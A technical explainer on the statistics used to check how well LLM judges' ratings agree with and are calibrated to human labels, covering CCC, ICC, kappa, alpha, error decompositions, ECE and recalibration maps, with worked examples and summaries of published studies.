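$$C_b = \frac{2}{v + 1/v + u^2}$$

Here $v$ is the spread ratio and $u$ is the bias divided by the square root of the product of the two standard deviations. The compressed model has $v$ = 0.25 and $u$ = 0, so $C_b$ = 2 / (0.25 + 4) = 0.47. A judge whose ratings were spread four times as widely as the labels would have $v$ = 4 and, with no bias, the same $C_b$. A wrong spread therefore lowers the CCC, but the CCC doesn't show whether the spread is too narrow or too wide. A judge with the right mean and spread but an $r$ of 0.47 would also have a CCC of 0.47, so a CCC is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports $r$, the bias and the spread ratio.

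Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EvalResearchBench*, give an example in which the CCC was a poor guide to ordering, although their data are AI models' test scores rather than risk ratings and human labels. They asked AI agents to design cheap test suites that would reproduce models' scores on 14 established benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra's suite had the highest CCC, 0.228 on average, and ordered 69.5% of pairs of models correctly. Grok 4.7's suite had almost the same CCC, 0.226, but ordered 74.9% of pairs correctly. Grok had given most of the weight in its office-work test to six of 20 questions. When Zhang and colleagues weighted all the questions in Grok's suite equally, the CCC rose substantially for coding and office work, but the share of correctly ordered pairs barely changed.

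### Two kinds of intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) comes from a model in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a residual. The "raters" here are the judge and the people whose labels it should match. In a table with $n$ items and $k$ raters, $MS_I$ is the mean square for items, which measures how much the items' average scores vary. $MS_R$ measures how much the raters' averages vary, and $MS_E$ measures whatever variation is left over. The two main versions are:

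$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{MS_I + (k-1)MS_E}$$

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{MS_I - MS_E}{MS_I + \frac{k}{n}(MS_R - MS_E) + (k-1)MS_E}$$

The extra term in the absolute-agreement version counts differences between the raters' average scores as error. Papers often write this version as ICC(A,1) or ICC(2,1), and the consistency version as ICC(C,1) or ICC(3,1). A $k$ in place of the 1 means the ICC is for the average of $k$ raters' scores, which is more reliable than one rater's score and so gives a higher value.

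For the shifted model, $MS_I$ is 2,000, $MS_R$ is 250 and $MS_E$ is 0. The consistency ICC is therefore 2,000/2,000 = 1.00, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 2,000 / (2,000 + 0.4 × 250) = 0.95. For the compressed model, $MS_I$ is 781.25, $MS_R$ is 0 and $MS_E$ is 281.25, so the consistency ICC is 500/1,062.5 = 0.47.

The consistency ICC ignores a shift in a judge's ratings but not compression, whereas Pearson's $r$ ignores both. A shift adds the same amount to every rating, and the ICC's statistical model assigns all of it to the rater effect. Compression adds 30 points to item A and takes 30 away from item E. No single rater effect can account for that, so it goes into the residual and counts as error. With two raters, the consistency ICC simplifies to $2\,\text{Cov}(x, y) / (\text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(y))$, which is the CCC without the term for the difference in means.

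The compressed model's absolute-agreement ICC is 0.53, slightly higher than its consistency ICC, because the sample is small and the two means are identical. Identical means make $MS_R - MS_E$ negative, which reduces the denominator. With hundreds of items, this term would be negligible, and the absolute-agreement ICC would be almost the same as the CCC.

Comparing an absolute-agreement ICC with Pearson's $r$ is a quick way to distinguish systematic differences in how raters use a scale from scatter. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each graded 176 workplace documents on scales with maximums of 20 and 22 points. Pearson's $r$ and ICC(2,1) were both 0.92, the mean absolute difference was 1.81 points and the bias was 0.34 points. Since the ICC was no lower than $r$, the two models evidently used the scales in nearly the same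 way, and almost all of their disagreement was scatter. This agreement is between two related models, so it doesn't show that either grades as a person would.

### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers who use ordered categories, such as levels 1 to 5, often report a weighted kappa. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement that would result if the ratings and labels were paired at random:

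$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

In the quadratically weighted version, each disagreement counts as the square of its distance, so a 1 against a 5 counts 16 times as much as a 1 against a 2. (Weights make no difference on yes/no decisions, where all disagreements are the same size.)

The shifted model's mean squared difference from the labels is 100. If every rating is paired with every label, the mean squared difference is 1,700, so kappa is 1 − 100/1,700 = 0.94. For the compressed model, kappa is 1 − 450/850 = 0.47. These values equal the CCC because the two formulas are algebraically identical when the categories are numbers.

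Sorting scores into categories first can greatly change the result. Suppose researchers divide the scale into five levels at 20, 40, 60 and 80, with each boundary value in the higher level. The labels and the shifted model's ratings both become 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Kappa is now 1, because the 10-point shift moves none of these five items to another level. The compressed model's ratings become 3, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and its kappa falls to 0.36.

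Krippendorff's alpha also divides observed disagreement by chance disagreement, but it calculates chance disagreement from all the scores pooled. Unlike kappa, it works with any number of raters and with items that some raters skipped, which makes it convenient for crowdsourced labels. Its interval version, which squares distances, penalizes both faults, giving 0.95 for the shifted model and 0.52 for the compressed one.

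The nominal version of alpha treats any two different scores as a complete disagreement. Alpha is then 0 for the shifted model, because none of its ratings exactly matches the label, and 0.18 for the compressed model, because it has one match, on item C. This reverses the order of the two models. Readers cannot interpret an "alpha" reported for numeric ratings unless the paper names the version.

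### The same errors on a narrower range of items

The CCC, the ICC, weighted kappa and alpha all divide by some measure of the variation in scores, so, like the correlation, they depend on which items are chosen. If the shifted model rates five items labeled 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, it is still 10 points low on each, so the MAE stays at 10, but the CCC drops from 0.94 to 0.50. The CCC drops by the same amount when the errors are randomly 10 points up or down, like those of the judge in the earlier table.

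The compressed model shows the opposite pattern. It would rate these five items 47.5, 48.75, 50, 51.25 and 52.5. Its CCC is still 0.47, because its ratings are still a quarter as spread out as the labels. Its MAE drops from 18 to 4.5, because none of these items are at the ends of the scale, where its errors are largest. By MAE, it is now more accurate than the shifted model on these items, but the MAE of 4.5 doesn't apply to items near the ends of the scale, such as blatant requests for help with murder.

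A benchmark of borderline cases makes a judge whose ratings span too narrow a range look good on MAE, and a benchmark full of extreme cases makes a judge whose ratings are consistently too high or too low look good on the CCC. Reporting MAE, the CCC and the standard deviation of the labels lets a reader notice either problem.

The table gives the results for the original five items. The last column shows what happens to each measure if the judge's random errors stay the same size but the items are more alike.

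| Measure | Shifted model | Compressed model | Penalizes a shift? | Penalizes compression? | Narrower range of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson, Spearman, Kendall | 1.00 | 1.00 | No | No | Falls |
| Bias | −10 | 0 | Yes | Only if labels are unbalanced | No change |
| MAE | 10 | 18 | Yes | Yes | No change |
| RMSE | 10 | 21.2 | Yes | Yes | No change |
| CCC | 0.94 | 0.47 | Yes | Yes | Falls |
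| Consistency ICC | 1.00 | 0.47 | No | Yes | Falls |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.95 | 0.53 | Yes | Yes | Falls |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.94 | 0.47 | Yes | Yes | Falls |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.95 | 0.52 | Yes | Yes | Falls |

None of the coefficients measures accuracy in points. When a judge spreads its ratings more widely, the CCC can rise even as the judge's squared error grows.

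### Bias, error and rank order in StrongREJECT

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced the StrongREJECT rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, an early safety study that kept these quantities separate. They suspected that existing tools exaggerated how well jailbreaks work. To check, they applied 17 jailbreak methods to 60 forbidden prompts and collected responses from four models, including one without safety training so that some responses would be genuinely harmful. Five people rated each of 1,361 responses from 1 to 5. The human label was the median rating, rescaled to 0 to 1.

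Here are the results for five of the nine automated evaluators:

| Evaluator | Bias | MAE, all responses | MAE, label above 0 | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.394 |
| PAIR | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.224 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI moderation API | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.103 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.023 | 0.084 | 0.244 | 0.900 |
| StrongREJECT, rubric | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.846 |

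PAIR asks a language model how far a response violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines, and the moderation API flags harmful text. Their overall MAEs are nearly the same, but PAIR's ratings were too high on average and the API's were too low. On responses that people rated above zero, the API was off by 0.761 on average, more than three quarters of the scale. Its overall MAE was still only 0.197 because there were few of these responses. The two MAEs imply that they made up at most 0.197/0.761 = 26% of the total. When most responses are harmless, an evaluator can get a low overall MAE by rating nearly everything zero, and the separate column for harmful responses reveals this.

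The last column gives the correlation between two rankings of the jailbreak methods by how harmful their responses were, one according to people and one according to the evaluator, rather than between the ratings and labels of individual responses. The 0.900 for the fine-tuned evaluator therefore supports using it to find the most effective jailbreak, but doesn't show how well it would order two responses to the same jailbreak. With only 17 methods, the difference between 0.846 and 0.900 could easily be chance.

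String matching, which counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, ranked the jailbreak methods partly in reverse order. Souly and colleagues argue that this happens because jailbreaks that overcome a model's safety training also tend to make it less capable. The model stops refusing, but its answers are often useless to an attacker.

These evaluators and the models they tested are old. The format of the table has aged better than its numbers.

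### An experiment with three grading scales

Li, Zhao and colleagues (*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) used the absolute-agreement ICC to test which scale brings model ratings closest to human ones. Twelve graduate students and six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same 150 items once on each of three scales, 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, all of which allowed fractions. The items came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. One of the benchmarks was ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements for testing hate speech detectors.

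Li and colleagues then compared the average human score with the average model score. The ICC was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. The MAE, divided by the length of the scale, was 0.111, 0.122 and 0.115 respectively. They conclude that 0–5 gives the best agreement and 0–10 the worst.

This ranking is uncertain. The ICCs for the 0–5 and 0–100 scales differ by only 0.013, while an ICC of 0.853 over 150 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.80 to 0.89 by the usual approximation. The comparison is more precise than this interval suggests because every scale was tested on the same items. However, Gemini's ICC on the 0–100 scale varied from 0.704 to 0.784 when the researchers changed only its temperature, which controls how random its output is. The best scale also depended on the benchmark. For MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, it was 0–10, which was the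 worst scale overall.

The poor result for 0–10 may have more to do with the human raters than with the models. The six women agreed with one another about equally well on 0–5 and 0–10, with ICCs of 0.933 and 0.932. Between 0–5 and 0–10, the six men's ICC fell from 0.904 to 0.836, and their agreement with the models fell from 0.839 to 0.751. Lower consistency among six raters in one round of grading is weak evidence against the 0–10 scale.

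A more robust finding is that the ICC and the MAE can rank benchmarks differently. On the 0–5 scale:

| Benchmark | ICC | MAE as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.102 |
| MoralChoice (moral judgments) | 0.891 | 0.095 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.130 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.582 | 0.100 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.157 |
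| MT-Bench (open-ended answers) | 0.517 | 0.085 |

The models' ratings were closest to people's on MT-Bench, with an MAE of 8.5% of the scale, but MT-Bench also had the lowest ICC. On ToxiGen the MAE was 13% and the ICC was 0.862. This is probably because the ToxiGen items covered a wider range. If the errors are roughly normal, these figures imply that scores on ToxiGen were almost three times as spread out as on MT-Bench. Someone who read only the ICCs would conclude that the models could judge toxicity but not answers to questions, and someone who read only the MAEs would conclude the reverse.

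Pooling also inflates the ICC, because mixing benchmarks adds large differences between types of item. The six ICCs in the table average 0.72, compared with 0.853 when pooled. The pooled figure describes the average of six models, not any one judge. On the 0–5 scale, the individual models' ICCs ranged from 0.596 for Mistral 7B to 0.816 for GPT-4o.

On ToxiGen, the models' scores barely depended on the scale, with an average ICC of 0.949 across the three scales. Jo and colleagues found that toxicity scores were very sensitive to the scale, which seems to conflict with this result, but their largest shifts came from scales with negative numbers, and all three scales here start at zero.

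### Several measures for one judge

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to mark answers to German law exams, with GPT-5.4-mini as the main judge. The study has the same structure as a test of risk ratings, although its subject isn't harm: it has a scale from 0 to 100, a cut-off (50 points to pass) and experts who often disagree. Three reviewers marked each of 45 answers without knowing who or what had written it. People wrote 30 of the answers, half of them with help from AI, and language models wrote the other 15.

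Nagl and colleagues report several statistics, each of which can reveal an error that the others miss. On the answers written by people, the main judge's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the average reviewer's. The judge's scores therefore followed the reviewers', but the judge could still have been far too strict. The bias was −0.01 points, so the judge was not too strict on average. The MAE was 10.8 points, so individual marks were often well off even though the errors cancelled out in the average. Because these statistics don't measure whether the right people pass, the researchers also calculated a kappa for the pass/fail decision, which was 0.60.

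On the answers by language models, Pearson's $r$ fell to 0.64, Spearman's rho to 0.49 and kappa to 0.40, while the MAE rose to 13.1. The bias was only −0.47 points, so a study that reported only the bias would have missed the decline.

Five other models marked the same answers. The paper gives the mean and standard deviation of each judge's differences from the average reviewer, which is enough to calculate Bland and Altman's limits of agreement. For the 15 answers by language models, three of the judges compare as follows:

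| Judge | Bias | Standard deviation of differences | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.5 | 16.2 | −32 to 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4 | 11.0 | −20 to 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 8.4 | 2 to 35 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the smallest bias and the most scatter. Gemini is close to a shifted model, because its marks were fairly uniformly about 18 points too high. Subtracting 18 from them would make Gemini the most accurate of the three on these answers, although 15 answers are too few to be sure. The same correction would be wrong for the answers by people, where Gemini's bias was only 6.8 points. Without correction, Gemini would give language models an advantage of about 11 points over people, and a single bias calculated for all 45 answers would not show this difference.

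The judges also differ less in how they rank AI systems than in the marks they give. Each judge marked answers by 12 systems. The other judges' rankings correlated with GPT-5.4-mini's at 0.92 to 0.97, but the share of answers that passed ranged from 58% with Claude Opus 4.7 to 88% with Qwen3.5-397B. When Nagl and colleagues subtracted each judge's bias, the pass rates still ranged from 46% to 62%. A constant correction would leave some disagreement like this if the judges' biases vary from answer to answer.

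### Verbal cut-offs and what can replace them

Many papers describe a coefficient in words. The most common scheme for kappa comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 labeled values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary. For the ICC, Koo and Li proposed in 2016 that values below 0.5 are poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. Krippendorff recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8. A coefficient of 0.70 would therefore be substantial under the first convention, moderate under the second and enough only for tentative conclusions under the third.

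Such labels give readers a shared vocabulary, and a threshold fixed in advance stops researchers from calling whatever they find good enough, provided the coefficient means the same thing in every study. The shifted model is off by 10 points on both sets of items, but its absolute-agreement ICC is 0.95 ("excellent") on the five original items and 0.56 ("moderate") on items with human labels from 40 to 60. Researchers can also change which label a result gets by choosing the consistency ICC over the absolute one, or by reporting the reliability of an average instead of a single rater.

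One way to describe agreement without an adjective is to set a tolerance based on the decision the ratings inform. If a platform removes posts rated 70 or above but has a moderator review those rated 60 to 80, errors of up to 10 points rarely cause a wrong removal without review. The platform can then measure what share of the judge's ratings fall within 10 points of their labels, particularly near the cut-off.

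Another benchmark is how closely people agree with one another. In BenGER, a single reviewer's marks had an ICC of 0.63, and the average of three had 0.84. The highest and lowest of the three marks for an answer were 23.9 points apart on average. If reviewers' marks are normally distributed, a fourth reviewer would typically differ from the average of the three by about 13 points. The judge's MAE of 10.8 on answers by people looks respectable by comparison, and its 13.1 on answers by language models is about what one more reviewer would have achieved. A verbal label for the correlation of 0.76 would not have shown how the judge compares with a human reviewer. When people disagree widely, though, a judge can match them without being very accurate.

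Nagl and colleagues' main criterion is a formal version of this comparison, a test that Calderon and colleagues published in 2025. The test removes one reviewer at a time and checks whether the judge or the removed reviewer is closer to the other reviewers' marks. Because the judge is cheaper than a reviewer, the test allows it to do slightly worse. The judge wins against a reviewer if the data rule out that the reviewer is closer more often than the judge by 15 percentage points or more. It passes overall if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

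On the answers written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed by each winning against three of the five reviewers, and the other four judges failed. On the answers written by language models, GPT-5.4-mini won against none of the reviewers. The small samples limit what the test can show. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items per reviewer, but these reviewers had marked between 7 and 21. No judge's 95% confidence interval lay entirely above one half, so Nagl and colleagues describe even the two passes as promising rather than established.

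## Calibration: what human label a given rating predicts

Once a judge is in use, a platform has a rating for every post and a human label for almost none of them. If a new post gets a 60, the platform needs to know what label to expect. A judge is calibrated if the expected label equals the rating, whatever the rating is:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = x$$

The left side is the average label $y$ among items rated $x$. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) describes a calibrated prediction as one that people can take "at face value".

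A rating can be calibrated even if it lacks absolute agreement with the label of every item that received it, because calibration compares the rating with the average of those labels. In the earlier example, the labels were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, with two items at each label, and the judge rated one item 10 points too high and the other 10 points too low. The judge never matched an item's label, but the two items it rated 20 have labels of 10 and 30, which average 20. The ratings 40, 60 and 80 also equal the average labels of their items. Only the ratings 0 and 100 are miscalibrated, because the item rated 0 has a label of 10 and the item rated 100 has a label of 90.

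Perfect agreement implies calibration, but a calibrated judge can still be useless. A judge that rates every item 50 is perfectly calibrated here, because the labels average 50, but it has no discrimination. Discrimination means that items with different ratings have different average labels. The compressed model discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, because the items it rates 40 are always labeled 10 and the items it rates 60 are always labeled 90.

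### The mean, the slope and the curve

The simplest check is calibration in the mean, which medical statisticians call calibration-in-the-large. For outcomes such as pain scores, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* defines it as the difference between the mean prediction and the mean outcome. For risk ratings, this difference is the bias, which is −10 for the shifted model and 0 for the compressed one.

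The calibration slope is the slope of the line that predicts labels from ratings. With $s_m$ and $s_h$ as the standard deviations of the model ratings and human labels, it equals

$$b = \frac{r\, s_h}{s_m}$$

The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means that the ratings are too extreme. The shifted model has a slope of 1 and the compressed model has a slope of 4.

A judge can get the total right and the slope wrong, or the reverse. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide for medical researchers, gives an example of each. A model that predicted deaths after a heart attack got the total almost exactly right, but its slope was 0.72 because it overestimated the high risks. A model that predicted the return of breast cancer had a slope of 1.10, with a confidence interval that included 1, but recurrences were 27% more common than it predicted.

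A judge can pass both checks and still be miscalibrated. Suppose a judge rates equal numbers of items 20, 50 and 80, and the human labels for those groups average 30, 30 and 90. The bias is 0 and the slope is 1, but an item rated 50 has an expected label of only 30. Researchers need the calibration curve to detect such errors. It plots the average label at each rating, and it lies on the diagonal if the judge is calibrated.

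If a judge uses only a few values, researchers can average the labels at each one. Otherwise they have to group the ratings or smooth the curve, and grouping can hide errors. In the guide's heart attack example, the model was worst at predicted risks above 0.2. With patients divided into ten equal groups, nine groups fell below 0.2 and the tenth averaged about 0.4, so most of the problem disappeared from the plot. The guide recommends a smoothed curve with a confidence interval. Gneiting and Resin instead fit the best curve that never slopes downward, which also avoids choosing groups arbitrarily.

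Some papers use "calibration slope" to mean the response slope, which comes from the opposite regression, predicting ratings from labels. For the noisy model, the response slope is exactly 1 and the calibration slope is 0.89. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compares judges' scores with workers' ratings of AI-written work, and plots curves that predict the judge's score from the worker's. A flat curve of this kind doesn't show what label to expect from a given score.

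Even for the right regression, the name "calibration slope" is misleading. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) reviewed 40 medical papers that used the slope and found that 30 explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. That interpretation can be wrong, as with the shifted model, which has a slope of 1 although every rating is 10 points too low.

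### Splitting up the squared error

The mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of the RMSE, separates into parts that correspond to a shift, a wrong slope and scatter. First split it into the squared bias and the variance of the differences:

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2 + s_m^2 + s_h^2 - 2r\,s_m s_h$$

Then add and subtract $r^2 s_h^2$. Three of the terms now form a perfect square:

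$$\text{MSE} = \underbrace{(\bar{x} - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{(s_m - r\,s_h)^2}_{\text{wrong slope}} + \underbrace{(1 - r^2)\,s_h^2}_{\text{scatter}}$$

The middle term equals $s_m^2(1 - b)^2$, so it is zero when the calibration slope $b$ is 1. The last term is the error that remains after the best linear correction.

| Model | Bias | Wrong slope | Scatter | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
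| Shifted | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Compressed | 0 | 450 | 0 | 450 |
| Noisy | 0 | 11.1 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Always 50 | 0 | 0 | 800 | 800 |

The correlation is undefined for a constant rating, so the last row uses zero. All of the compressed model's error is in the middle term, (7.07 − 28.28)² = 450. The shifted and noisy models have the same MSE, but subtracting a constant would remove all of the shifted model's error and would not reduce the noisy model's.

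The middle term is also zero only when the spread of the ratings is $r$ times the spread of the labels, so a narrow spread isn't a fault in itself.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this decomposition in 1988 as a skill score, and climpred, a Python package for checking climate forecasts, still calculates that score. It equals 1 − MSE/$s_h^2$, the fraction by which the ratings reduce the mean squared error compared with always giving the mean label. The compressed model's skill score is 1 − 450/800 = 0.44, even though its squared correlation is 1.

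Murphy's version measures calibration against a straight line. Gneiting and Resin use the whole curve:

$$\text{MSE} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration is the mean squared gap between each rating and the average label at that rating. Discrimination is the variance of those average labels, and uncertainty is the variance of the individual labels. For the noisy model, two of the ten items have a gap of 10, so miscalibration is 20, and miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty is 20 − 720 + 800 = 100. For the judge that gives every item a 50, the same sum is 0 − 0 + 800 = 800.

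### Ratings meant as probabilities

If a rating is a probability of harm and the label is yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, the mean squared error is called the Brier score. Suppose a model gives 100 posts a probability of 0.8 and another 100 posts a probability of 0.2. People find 60 of the first group and 40 of the second harmful. The model is overconfident, because the correct probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Its Brier score is 0.28, which splits as before:

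- Miscalibration is 0.04, because both probabilities are off by 0.2.
- Discrimination is 0.01, because the two groups' rates of harm are each 0.1 from the overall rate of 0.5.
- Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Assigning 0.5 to every post would give a Brier score of 0.25. This model scores worse than that, although its ratings do distinguish the two groups.

Papers on language models more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the items into bins by predicted probability, take the gap between the mean prediction $\bar{p}_k$ and the observed rate $\bar{o}_k$ in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of items $n_k$:

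$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\lvert \bar{p}_k - \bar{o}_k \rvert$$

In the example, the ECE is 0.2 with two bins. With a single bin, it is 0, because the mean prediction and the overall rate of harm are both 0.5. Too many bins can inflate the ECE, because each bin then holds few items. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 0.5 for every item in a bin of ten, chance alone produces an average gap of 0.12 between the prediction and the observed rate of harm.

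Many studies also bin by the model's confidence in its own verdict, which is $p$ if it flags the post and $1 - p$ if it doesn't, and compare confidence with accuracy. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) did this for six general-purpose open models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful items. The ECE ranged from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.368 for Llama 3.1 8B, and every model was overconfident. Bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of items gave results within 0.003 of each other.

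A model with a low ECE can still be a poor moderator. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE of the five models that Hu ranked, 0.127, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Hu also calculated ECE separately by label, and Llama 3.1 8B got 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. These two figures show that its errors are mostly false alarms, but they aren't evidence of miscalibration. If a calibrated model rates 100 posts 0.7 and 70 are harmful, it flags all 100. It is right about every harmful post and wrong about every harmless one, so both groups show a large gap between confidence and accuracy.

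Hu corrected the overconfidence with temperature scaling, which converts the probability to log-odds, divides by a constant $T$ and converts back. A probability of 0.99 becomes 0.85 with OLMo's fitted $T$ of 2.7 and 0.62 with Llama's $T$ of 9.0. Fitting $T$ for each model on half of the items cut the ECE on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. But dividing log-odds by a positive number never moves a probability across 0.5, so Llama still flagged 85% of the harmless items.

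Earlier work found that the best correction depended on the task. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested classifiers that screen prompts and responses. Temperature scaling helped more with responses, while contextual calibration helped more with prompts.

### Why a severity of 70 is not a 70% chance

Dividing a severity rating by 100 doesn't turn it into a probability. Suppose a judge rates every post in two sets of ten at 70. In the first set, all ten posts have a human label of 70. In the second, seven have a label of 100 and three have a label of 0. The judge is calibrated on both sets, since the mean label in each is 70. The platform should remove seven posts from the second set whether its cut-off is 60 or 80, but it should remove all of the first set at 60 and none of it at 80.

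A calibrated severity rating gives only the average label, so the probability that a label exceeds a cut-off also depends on how the labels scatter around the rating. It would also be wrong to divide severity ratings by 100 and compute an ECE or Brier score, unless the label was measured on the same severity scale. In that case, the Brier score is the MSE in different units.

### Maps from ratings to labels

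Researchers can use a judge's calibration curve to correct its ratings instead of retraining it. They can collect human labels for a sample of items, fit a map from ratings to labels, and apply the map to every new rating. They should test the map on labels they didn't use to fit it. The main kinds of map differ in how many assumptions they require about the curve.

A linear map is the regression line, which for the compressed model is −150 + 4 × rating. It works if the calibration curve is roughly straight, and it has only two numbers to estimate, so a small sample can be enough. It can also return values outside the scale, as it would if the compressed model gave a 70, which maps to 130.

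An isotonic map can take any shape as long as a higher rating never predicts a lower label. Suppose the ratings 30, 40, 50 and 60 each have the same number of items, with average labels of 20, 45, 35 and 80. The drop from 45 to 35 breaks the rule, so the method merges those two groups and predicts their average, 40, for both. It repeats this until no drops remain. An isotonic map fits a curved relationship much better than a straight line does, but it needs more labels and gives some different ratings the same prediction.

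An ordinal map uses only the rank of a rating. In quantile matching, a rating higher than 90% of the judge's ratings becomes the label that is higher than 90% of the human labels. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) treats judge scores as ordered categories instead of measurements, so it uses this approach. Quantile matching assumes that the ratings and labels come from the same mix of items. It also reproduces the distribution of the human labels even if the judge is inaccurate. For example, randomly shuffling the judge's ratings would leave the share of each label unchanged but assign the labels to items at random.

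The number of human labels available affects which correction works better. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear correction with a flexible neural network map on a scale from 1 to 5. With 100 labeled items, the linear correction matched the distribution of human scores better, and the two methods had about the same MAE. With 1,500, the flexible map did better on every measure. The advantage switches somewhere in the wide range between those two sizes.

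A calibration map can also use information besides the rating. Judges often favour long responses regardless of quality, so a long response rated 7 may deserve a lower predicted label than a short one with the same rating. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) fits a smooth function of the rating and the response's length, then applies an isotonic step. Including length made its ranking of systems more accurate.

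### Predicting labels or matching their distribution

Many papers use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean giving the ratings the same distribution as the labels. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, asked four models to rate how successful conversations between strangers were. Across 1,636 conversations, the best rank correlation between the models' ratings and scores derived from the speakers' own survey answers was only 0.32. They then fitted linear maps on 8, 32 or 128 conversations and measured how far the distribution of mapped ratings was from that of the human scores.

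With 32 randomly chosen conversations, the distance was 0.70 for the raw ratings and 0.51 after a map that gave them the same mean and standard deviation as the human scores. The least-squares line increased the distance to 0.77, but this doesn't mean it predicts badly. When the correlation is weak, the best prediction for any conversation is close to the average, so a line that predicts well produces ratings that vary much less than the labels. The matching map restores the spread, but its calibration slope is $r$. If $r$ is 0.3, a conversation whose mapped rating is 10 points above average has an expected label only 3 points above average.

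Züfle and colleagues also applied the maps to 200 phone calls about flight bookings with an AI system or a human agent. The average distance between two judges' distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29 for overall success. The judges now used the same scale, but not necessarily correctly. Most picked the better of two calls no more often than a rule that always chose the shorter one.

### What recalibration achieved on real judges

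*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) fitted isotonic maps for three judges that had scored diagnoses more strictly than an expert panel on quality and patient safety. The fit used 300 panel scores for language models' diagnoses and 30 for ward doctors' diagnoses. Afterwards, the mean difference from the panel was zero and the judges agreed with each other much better. Isotonic regression always preserves the mean of the labels it is fitted on, so the zero difference isn't evidence that the maps would work for new patients. The maps also narrowed the range of scores by raising the low ones while the maximum stayed at 5.

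Lyu and Thompson tested their maps on held-out tasks. Their data come from a survey in which US workers rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Ratings ran from 1 to 9, and 7 or more meant the response was usable without edits. They compared 4,501 of these ratings with scores from 33 judge configurations, including versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini. The workers found 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the judges found between 3.0% and 97.9% acceptable, depending on the configuration.

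Isotonic recalibration reduced the bias to at most 0.003 points for each of the 32 configurations with nearly complete scores, but correcting the average did little to help predict a particular rating. The best configuration still explained only 8.5% of the variance in the workers' ratings. Each response had a single rater, so some of the remaining variance is noise that no judge could predict.

The estimated share of acceptable responses was also still wrong, with a median error of 10.7 percentage points when Lyu and Thompson counted recalibrated scores of 7 or more. The recalibrated scores are predicted averages, so they vary less than individual ratings, and the workers' mean of 6.97 was just below the cut-off. When the researchers instead fitted a map from scores directly to the probability of acceptance, the error in the overall share fell to 0.1 points or less. However, a constant equal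 to the acceptance rate in the fitting data did about as well without any judge. Reports of a small error after recalibration should include this comparison, because it shows whether the judge contributed anything.

### When a map stops working

A calibration map describes one judge, with one prompt, on one mix of items. In Lyu and Thompson's results, the bias barely changed on a second set of tasks rated by different workers. It was −2.50 and −2.49 for GPT-5.4-mini, and −1.41 both times for Claude Haiku 4.5. But one fine-tuned model had a bias of +1.21 when it scored responses one at a time and −0.65 when it saw examples and scored a group of responses together. If someone had subtracted 1.21 to correct the first bias and then switched prompts, the bias would have been −1.86, almost three times as large as without the correction.

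A new model version can change the scale in the same way, so it needs new labels or at least a new run on the old labeled items. Züfle and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed set of 32 labeled conversations and running every new judge on it. People only have to label this set once.

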